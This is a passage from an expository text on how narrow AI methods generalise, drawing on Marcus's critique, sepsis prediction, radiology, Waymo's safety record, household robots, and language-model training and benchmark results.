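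Underspecification is easier to remedy than a conflict between the data and the purpose, because a developer can run extra tests and choose a network that passes them, often without losing ordinary accuracy. But someone must first think of the right tests. The builders of expert systems had similar difficulty foreseeing every case their rules would have to cover.

### Marcus's critique of deep learning

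Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, based a general argument on failures of this kind. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten limits of the method, including its need for huge amounts of data, opacity, poor handling of cause and effect, and trouble with inferences that go beyond what a text states. Marcus argued that many of these limits arise because networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and break down on inputs further away.

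In his simplest demonstration, from the 1990s, Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. Given 15 (1111), a network answered 14 (1110). The last digit of an even binary number is always 0, so "copy the other digits and end with 0" fits the examples as well as "copy the number" does. Marcus found the same weakness in newer work. A network that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into short passages, the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering systems fell from 75% to 36%.

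Marcus concluded that deep learning might be "approaching a wall", and that reaching AGI would require other tools too, including symbolic methods. His argument was influential. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists eight published arguments about the specifics of current methods and cites Marcus for every one. The group adds that a critic can reject such an argument by arguing either that general intelligence doesn't need the ability in question or that current methods can produce it.

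Some of his claims no longer hold. He wrote that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Language models, which are deep-learning systems, now answer such questions easily. He also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a new concept from a verbal definition, but a language model can now do this from a sentence in its instructions. Deep learning did not hit a wall when he suggested it might, and the collapse in funding he feared did not happen then either. But nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", so he was mostly describing the systems of 2018.

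Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. By 2022, in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he had reduced the list largely to unreliability and trouble with unusual circumstances. He described a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign until the driver intervened. He said the system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but not the two together. Such rare combinations remained a central problem for driverless cars.

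Even if he is right about why networks fail, he could be wrong about how much they can do. If developers can widen the training data until few real cases differ much from it, networks will still have this weakness, but it will matter less.

### Broader training data

Defenders of deep learning made roughly this reply, pointing to pre-training. Developers first train a network on a huge, varied collection of data, then fine-tune it by training it further on the task they care about. D'Amour and colleagues compared their standard network with a larger one pre-trained on about 300 million other images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard network scored 25.9% and the pre-trained one 52.0%. On images with severe motion blur, they scored 10.0% and 51.5%.

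The pre-trained network was also much bigger, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI published a cleaner comparison in 2021 with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and an older network trained only on ImageNet both scored 76.2% on the ImageNet test. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%. Two classifiers with the same test score can therefore handle a shift very differently, and here the more broadly trained one did better.

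Researchers still disagree about why CLIP works. It may have learned to cope with unfamiliar images, or training on web images may have made more of them familiar. In 2024, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by training CLIP-style models only on natural photographs, leaving out drawings, paintings and similar images. They found that a significant part of CLIP's usual performance on such pictures had come from similar pictures in the training data. This supports Marcus's account of how networks generalise, though the explanation may not matter to someone who only wants drawings classified. Pre-training also did not eliminate underspecification. When D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of their pre-trained network, the scores varied about five times as much on ObjectNet as on the ordinary test.

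### Sepsis alarms in American hospitals

Hospital records differ from place to place, and because they are private, a developer can't collect them from the web as OpenAI collected pictures. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

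In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

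Different patients were only part of the explanation. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a team member as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so this input, like the ink around the skin lesions, can reflect the doctor's suspicion.

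In 2022 Epic released a second version that avoids some of these faults and that a hospital can fit to its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the scores it produced in live use over 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same encounters, and it beat the old version at every site.

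The differences between hospitals remained large even after local fitting. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even at the right settings, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to have sepsis. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model is better at detecting infections that patients bring with them than those they develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department and the AUC was 0.90, compared with 39% and 0.82 at Michigan. If they are right, the gap in performance reflects a change in the mix of cases, as in the specialist hospital example.

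The study probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. It excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up as many as 30% of the sepsis cases at one site. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and drugs that the study used to identify sepsis. The improvement over the first version is still clear, but it came partly from refitting the model for each health system, so it is weaker evidence that a single trained model can work well at a new hospital.

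### AI in radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In his 2022 essay, Marcus counted "automated radiologists" among the products that companies had publicised and never delivered. Hospitals have since adopted a lot of radiology software without replacing the radiologists. By late 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. That year, American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places.

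The best evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening where software scored the mammograms and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. With the software, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and did 44% fewer readings. In later results, published in January 2026, cancers that came to light between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, which was enough to show that the new procedure was no worse.

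Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 on 463,094 women at twelve German screening sites. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.7. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so this comparison is less reliable than the Swedish one. But the study covers many sites in ordinary use, where the Covid models and the first sepsis model did badly.

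Mammograms suit a learned classifier unusually well because clinics take them from standard angles and the question is nearly always whether there is cancer. In both studies, a radiologist still read the images. A chest scan can show hundreds of conditions, some too rare to supply many training examples. Oxipit's ChestLink received European certification in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. It passes the rest to a person.

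## Restricting the situation so that a narrow method works: aircraft landing, driving and robots

Most narrow systems reach everyday use the way ChestLink and the breast-screening software did. People simplify the situation until the method works, and handle the remaining cases themselves. This practice is older than useful AI, and Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed in 1973 about what it proved.

Lighthill argued that AI programs had to compete with conventional engineering, and gave landing large aircraft as an example. Pilots need intricate skills to do this safely, but the British firm Smith's Aviation had built an automatic system that did it better than people. The regulator certified the system after demanding evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million.

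An automatic landing system relies on radio beams from transmitters beside the runway, which mark the correct path down. A receiver measures how far the aircraft has strayed from that path, and a circuit continually adjusts the controls to reduce the error. The system doesn't have to recognise a runway or check whether anything is standing on it.

McCarthy agreed that nobody should use AI for this job, because the radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was guaranteed to be clear. He wrote that AI would be necessary for landing on a dirt strip with no radio aids. The system would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from roads, and watch for cows, potholes and mud. Driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still, and AI techniques were not nearly ready for it.

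Lighthill's example shows that a simple method can be extremely reliable once people have prepared the situation. But they have to prepare every runway, and the method can't land an aircraft in a field. Newer systems still depend on such preparation. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first certified in 2020, can land a small aircraft after the pilot collapses, but it chooses from a stored database of suitable runways.

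### The parts of a driverless car

Driving is a better test of McCarthy's point than landing aircraft, because a city can't clear its streets the way an airport clears a runway. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software works out where the car is, identifies the objects around it, predicts how they will move, chooses a path, and converts it into steering and braking. If a cyclist ahead is approaching a parked van, for example, the software has to recognise both, predict that the cyclist will swing out, and slow the car in time. Neural networks do most of the recognition and prediction, and a growing share of the planning.

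Waymo makes automated driving easier by mapping the streets beforehand. The map records lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights, so the software mainly has to deal with whatever moves or has changed. The map does part of the job that radio beams do at an airport, but it can't keep animals off the road.

The company also limits each car to an operating domain, the conditions, such as place and weather, in which it may run. Waymo's cars have "high automation", which needs no human driver within such limits, but not "full automation", which works wherever and whenever a person could drive. Regulators set some of the limits. In November 2025, California extended the permitted area from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

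When the software can't interpret something, it can send a question to a person in a control centre. The person supplies information, and the software continues to drive. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is more than 40 cars per assistant, too many for people to be steering them all, but the assistants still handle some situations that the software can't.

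Those situations belong to the long tail, the many rare events that together make up a substantial share of what can happen. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd event, such as a mattress in the road or a horse at a junction, and each occurs once in a million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would probably never meet a given kind, but a fleet would meet one of the thousand every thousand miles on average. Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week in the spring of 2026, which would mean about 4,000 such encounters every week. Engineers can collect examples of the more common kinds, but they can't list all the others in advance.

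### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Because nobody can list every situation, developers also judge a system by how often it crashes. Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure, because they are so rare per mile. Suppose a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than *r*, the fleet must drive so far that a rate of *r* would have given it at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

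$$n \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. With one fatal crash the requirement is about 435 million miles, and with two it is about 578 million. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes, although other drivers appear to have started both. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after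 being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human death rate includes crashes regardless of who caused them, so a fair comparison has to include these two.

The smaller a fleet's safety advantage over human drivers, the more miles it takes to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Human drivers have about 77 police-reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher.

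### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo itself has compared their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
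| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The company does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result.

The human rates come from police records for the same counties and exclude freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. That correction favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

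Waymo has an interest in the result, but companies must report these crashes to the federal government, the data are public, and the methods have passed peer review. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims from an earlier 25 million miles of driving and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers generally. The reduction was still 90% when compared only with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment.

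For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a reporter read Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them, another road user had run into the Waymo, most often from behind. But a Waymo can be partly to blame for a crash without hitting anything. One stopped in a freeway lane after a routing error, and a car pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Because Waymo wrote these accounts, they may be more favorable to its cars than an independent investigation would be.

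Raw crash counts are a poor guide to safety. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The human rates include drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful person. It also covers only the streets and conditions in which the company has chosen to operate, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

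### Failures in 2025 and 2026

Some of Waymo's worst failures barely appear in the crash statistics, because nobody was hurt. The Austin school district recorded 19 occasions on which Waymos illegally passed its stopped school buses, once while a pupil was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The software had a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which is sensible for city buses. But after stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and drove on, according to the recall document quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025).

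Waymo changed the software in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry a year later into whether the change had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

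Remote assistance failed in a different way when a power cut turned off traffic lights across parts of San Francisco in December 2025. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and cars stalled in traffic, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). A small team can support a large fleet only if the cars' difficulties are mostly independent, but a power cut affects every junction in a district at once.

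In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. The software slowed down for standing water on faster roads but did not always stop. Waymo responded that day by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). These changes made the cars safer by keeping them away from flooded roads, but did not make the software better at judging water.

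Another fault involved memory. In May 2026, a Waymo correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand, but then passing vehicles hid the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on the recall in Tiền Phong, explains that the software stopped applying the officer's instruction when the officer was out of sight. A learner driver knows that an order to stop still applies when a lorry blocks the view. Programmers working on symbolic AI faced a related difficulty, known as the frame problem.

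Freeway roadworks have been the most persistent problem. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered closed construction zones, and resumed in July with new software, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars entered closed lanes 11 more times, including three times after the company again narrowed the permitted conditions on 6 November. None of these entries caused a collision, but on 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. The crash figures above exclude freeways, so they do not cover this problem.

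### Scaling up, or narrowing the world

On an optimistic reading, a narrow method has scaled up to just the kind of situation McCarthy had in mind. Waymo's cars drive in ordinary San Francisco traffic, where they have to deal with cyclists, double-parked vans and drivers who run red lights. The service has also spread quickly, from five cities in November 2025 to 15 metropolitan areas a year later (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Expansion at that pace would be hard to explain if engineers had to rebuild the system for every city, although more money and staff probably helped.

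Sceptics answer that Waymo has restricted the driving conditions to suit its method. It chooses the cities, maps the streets, keeps cars away from bad weather and employs people to answer queries from the cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly point out that the crash data come entirely from urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. A driver from Phoenix can rent a car in Norway and drive it through snow without anyone mapping the route, though probably badly at first.

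Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different kinds of scaling up. Waymo's system handles many more places and moving objects than its early versions, with few injuries. That is strong evidence against the claim that learned methods work only in tidy settings, but it isn't evidence of breadth, since the system still only drives. The software often copes with a new street or a strange vehicle, but its repeated trouble with school buses and roadworks suggests that engineers still have to correct some kinds of case one at a time, and that their first correction may not cover the next variation.

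### Why robots find easy things hard

Robots that handle objects are further from working well than self-driving cars. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, but a household robot has to touch them constantly, and a small error in grip or force can ruin the job. In 1972 Lighthill reported that researchers everywhere were disappointed with robots' hand-eye coordination. Their machines needed a great deal of computing time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. He saw negligible hope of reaching human levels, and described the aim at the time as something like what an octopus can learn.

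The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of this difficulty, now called Moravec's paradox, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that making computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests was fairly easy, but giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without effort and don't notice how hard they are, while abstract reasoning is recent and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

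The evolutionary account can't be the whole explanation, because factory robots have welded car bodies faster and more precisely than people for decades. This works because each body arrives in the same position. Draughts is also a closed situation, with exact rules and a fixed board. Much of the paradox may therefore come from comparing mental tasks in closed situations with physical tasks in open ones. Robots also lack readily available training data, since the web holds vast amounts of text but few records of the forces a hand applies to a wet plate.

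#### Warehouses

Robots can do a lot in warehouses, where their owner controls the building. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these machines are low, wheeled platforms that slide under a shelving unit and carry it to a worker. They follow markers on the floor of an area that people normally stay out of, so they don't have to recognise a child or a dropped coat. For years the worker did the hard part, picking one item out of a crowded bin.

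Amazon has begun to automate some of that too. In May 2025 it presented Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses at roughly a worker's speed. When Vulcan can't move an item, it passes the job to a person. This arrangement resembles ChestLink's, and it is worthwhile because a worker is always nearby.

#### Homes

A home has no floor markers or staff on call, and its owner moves things around. The newer approach is to train one general policy on data from many places. The policy is a neural network that converts camera images and a written instruction into movements. The American company Physical Intelligence tested such a policy, π0.5, in April 2025. It had trained the network on about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots in around 100 homes, plus a larger amount of data from other robots and the web. In kitchens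 and bedrooms that were not in the training data, the robot put dishes in a sink, put clothes in a laundry basket and tidied bedding.

The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100, the policy did roughly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version that had trained in that home. This suggests that broad training data can reduce the effect of distribution shift for robots, as it did for image classifiers. But the researchers gave credit for each completed step, so a robot could score well without finishing a job, and it still sometimes failed with unfamiliar drawer handles.

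Success rates depend heavily on the task. Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues reported in 2024 that robot policies for five simple jobs, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag, succeeded 74% of the time in new places. The rate rose to 90% when a language model checked the result and the robot retried after a failure. Each job had its own policy and about a thousand demonstrations, so the systems were narrow, but they usually worked in unfamiliar rooms.

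Robot policies do worse on longer or fiddlier jobs. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence gave a newer policy extra training on each of a set of chores, such as turning a sock right side out and washing a greasy pan, and it succeeded in 52% of attempts. In a 2025 competition on 50 tasks in simulated homes, the winning entry scored 26% with credit for partial completion and fully completed about 12% of its attempts. Errors accumulate over the steps of a chore, as in the cube-stacking example.

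Companies that sell household robots also use people to handle what the machines can't, and rely on them much more than Waymo does. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it that month, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every chore she saw, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

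## One training objective, many tasks: language models

Unlike a robot maker, a company that builds a language model can collect trillions of words of training data from the web. The model learns from this text by predicting the next word. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) note in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that people don't ordinarily do this as a task in its own right. For decades, engineers used language models mainly as parts of narrow systems. A speech recogniser, for instance, used one to determine that a speaker had probably said "recognise speech" and not "wreck a nice beach". Models first trained on the same objective now translate, answer questions and write programs.

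### Predicting the next word

At each position in a text, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the words so far. Its loss on a text of *T* words is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where *w*ₜ is the word that actually comes next and θ stands for the model's weights. The loss is zero if the model gives every actual word a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, as it does for a network that classifies photographs, but nobody has to label anything because the text itself supplies the right answers. (In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

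Suppose a language model is predicting the last word of "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large", a sentence adapted from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in language. If the model has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 words, "large" gets a probability of 0.00002 and the loss on that word is 10.8. If it has learned enough grammar to know that an adjective often follows "too", it might give "large" a probability of 0.002, for a loss of 6.2. If it has also learned that sentences about fitting tend to mention size, it might give "large" and "small" 0.3 each, which lowers the loss to 1.2.

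To do better, the model has to choose between "large" and "small" based on which object is meant to go inside the other. If the sentence had read "because the suitcase is too", the right word would have been "small", so a fixed preference for either word would do badly on one of the two sentences. A model that takes the objects into account might give "large" a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.5.

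Knowing facts and being able to calculate lower the loss in the same way. A model predicts the next word after "The capital of Australia is" better if it has stored "Canberra". It could also memorise that 408 follows "17 × 24 =", but no collection of text contains every multiplication, so a general procedure for multiplying would lower the loss on more of them.

Reasoning lowers the average loss only slightly, though. Reducing the loss on the last word of the trophy sentence from 1.2 to 0.5 lowers the average over its 13 words by only about 0.05, and many sentences contain no word that needs such reasoning. This is probably one reason early language models wrote fluent sentences well before they could reason reliably. The objective also rewards anything else that helps predict the text, including common mistakes. If enough web pages list Sydney as Australia's capital, the model lowers its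 loss by giving "Sydney" some probability.

### Training models to follow instructions and solve problems

A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more quiz questions, because web pages often list them together. In instruction training, people write good responses to a wide range of requests, and developers train the model to predict those responses. People may also compare pairs of the model's answers. A second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the model produce answers that this network scores highly.

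OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to answers from GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Instruction training can also help with tasks it doesn't cover. In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained a model on instructions for dozens of datasets, leaving out one whole kind of task at a time. The model generally did much better on the omitted kind than the same model without instruction training.

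Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the program compares the answer with the right one or, for a coding problem, runs the code. A team at the chip company NVIDIA, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, gave a model 64 programming problems at each training step and had it make 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version of this method, the training procedure compares the reward *r*ᵢ for each attempt with the average for the same problem:

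$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then makes the words of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. The method is also crude, because an attempt can run to 255,000 tokens and the single reward at the end doesn't show which steps were good.

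The model can learn to reason without examples, although they can help. In the NVIDIA experiment, imitating worked solutions from another model raised the smaller model's score on a set of contest problems from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning added less than two points. OpenAI got much more from reinforcement learning with its own, larger models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, which had not had this kind of training, outperformed 11% of competitors on the contest website CodeForces, while o1, which had, outperformed 89%.

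### General models displace specialised ones

Commercial translation services used to train networks specifically for translation on millions of sentences paired with their translations. Researchers compare translation systems each year at a conference called WMT. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below general language models on every task in the 2025 comparison. Google's general model Gemini 2.5 won most often when people judged the translations. Most of the research teams that entered also built on language models, usually by fine-tuning them for translation.

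By 2020, general language models had begun to match specialised systems at question answering. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 on trivia questions by putting a few examples in its input, without adjusting its weights. It answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 68.0% for a system that was fine-tuned for the task and could look things up. But on a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-3 scored only 29.9%, compared with 44.5% for the specialised system. Specialised systems kept their lead on some tasks until developers built larger general models and trained them to follow instructions.

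General models were slower to succeed at difficult programming. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4 solved 8.7% on the first attempt and 20.2% with the best method tested, which helped it look up earlier solutions and revise its own.

OpenAI was soon able to compare specialised and general designs directly. It built a specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils with six problems and a maximum score of 600. Engineers trained o1 further on programming and designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points,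 while choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156.

OpenAI later tried its next general model, o3, on the same problems without that procedure. The model wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had also developed its own way of checking a fast program, which was to write a slow but simple one and compare their results. This partly replaced what the engineers had built by hand.

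This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the hand-designed procedure, because o3 had also received much more training. OpenAI also ran the test itself, after the contest. But the comparison shows that one further round of general training helped more than careful design for this contest.

By late 2026, researchers were again building specialised systems, this time by adapting general models. Ficek and colleagues adapted one of NVIDIA's general models for the 2026 IOI and scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it. The team had also designed a procedure in which the model writes up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and uses their scores to write the next batch. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the system averaged 344 points after one round and 502 after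 five. Without this procedure, general models can still outperform specialised ones. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2, a general model from a Chinese company, earned 66.0% of the points, while the larger of NVIDIA's two specialised models earned 50.7%.

### How far skill spreads from one task to another

A model might be good at many tasks because the tasks draw on the same ability, or because its developers trained it on each of them. One way to find out is to train a model on a single subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for correct answers. The team then tested the copies on mathematics,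 other reasoning tasks such as coding and medical questions, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

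Both copies improved at mathematics and other reasoning, but imitation more than halved the scores on tasks that need little reasoning. This may be because it changed the model's habits where no change was useful. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the imitating copy's word choices differed from the original model's at 158 points, often with words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" from the worked solutions. The other copy's differed at only 14. The team also tested more than 20 models that other groups had trained for reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by imitation often lost some.

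The gains in other kinds of reasoning may be smaller than they look. About two-thirds of the increase after reinforcement learning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The original model had no instruction training, so it may have scored poorly partly because its answers weren't in the expected form. The coding score rose less, from 29.7% to 40.6%. Training on mathematics can improve other skills, but the effect depends on the training method, and a bad choice of method can weaken them.

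*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, analyzes many models' scores on many tests. It uses principal component analysis, which in effect summarizes each model's scores as a single number. That number accounted for about half of the variation in all the scores, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that models' rankings on two tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, typically had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for tests of different kinds. A model's rank in mathematics is thus nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

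Newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone produces high correlations between these scores, whether or not one underlying ability drives them all. Shoe size similarly correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, a developer who improves one underlying ability improves performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one.

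One piece of evidence favours the contingent explanation. After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern that mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's models. The Claude models did better than expected at operating software over several steps, and worse on images and very hard mathematics, which fitted Anthropic's focus on programming agents. If improving one skill improved all of them equally, that focus would have left no pattern. However, the pattern was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

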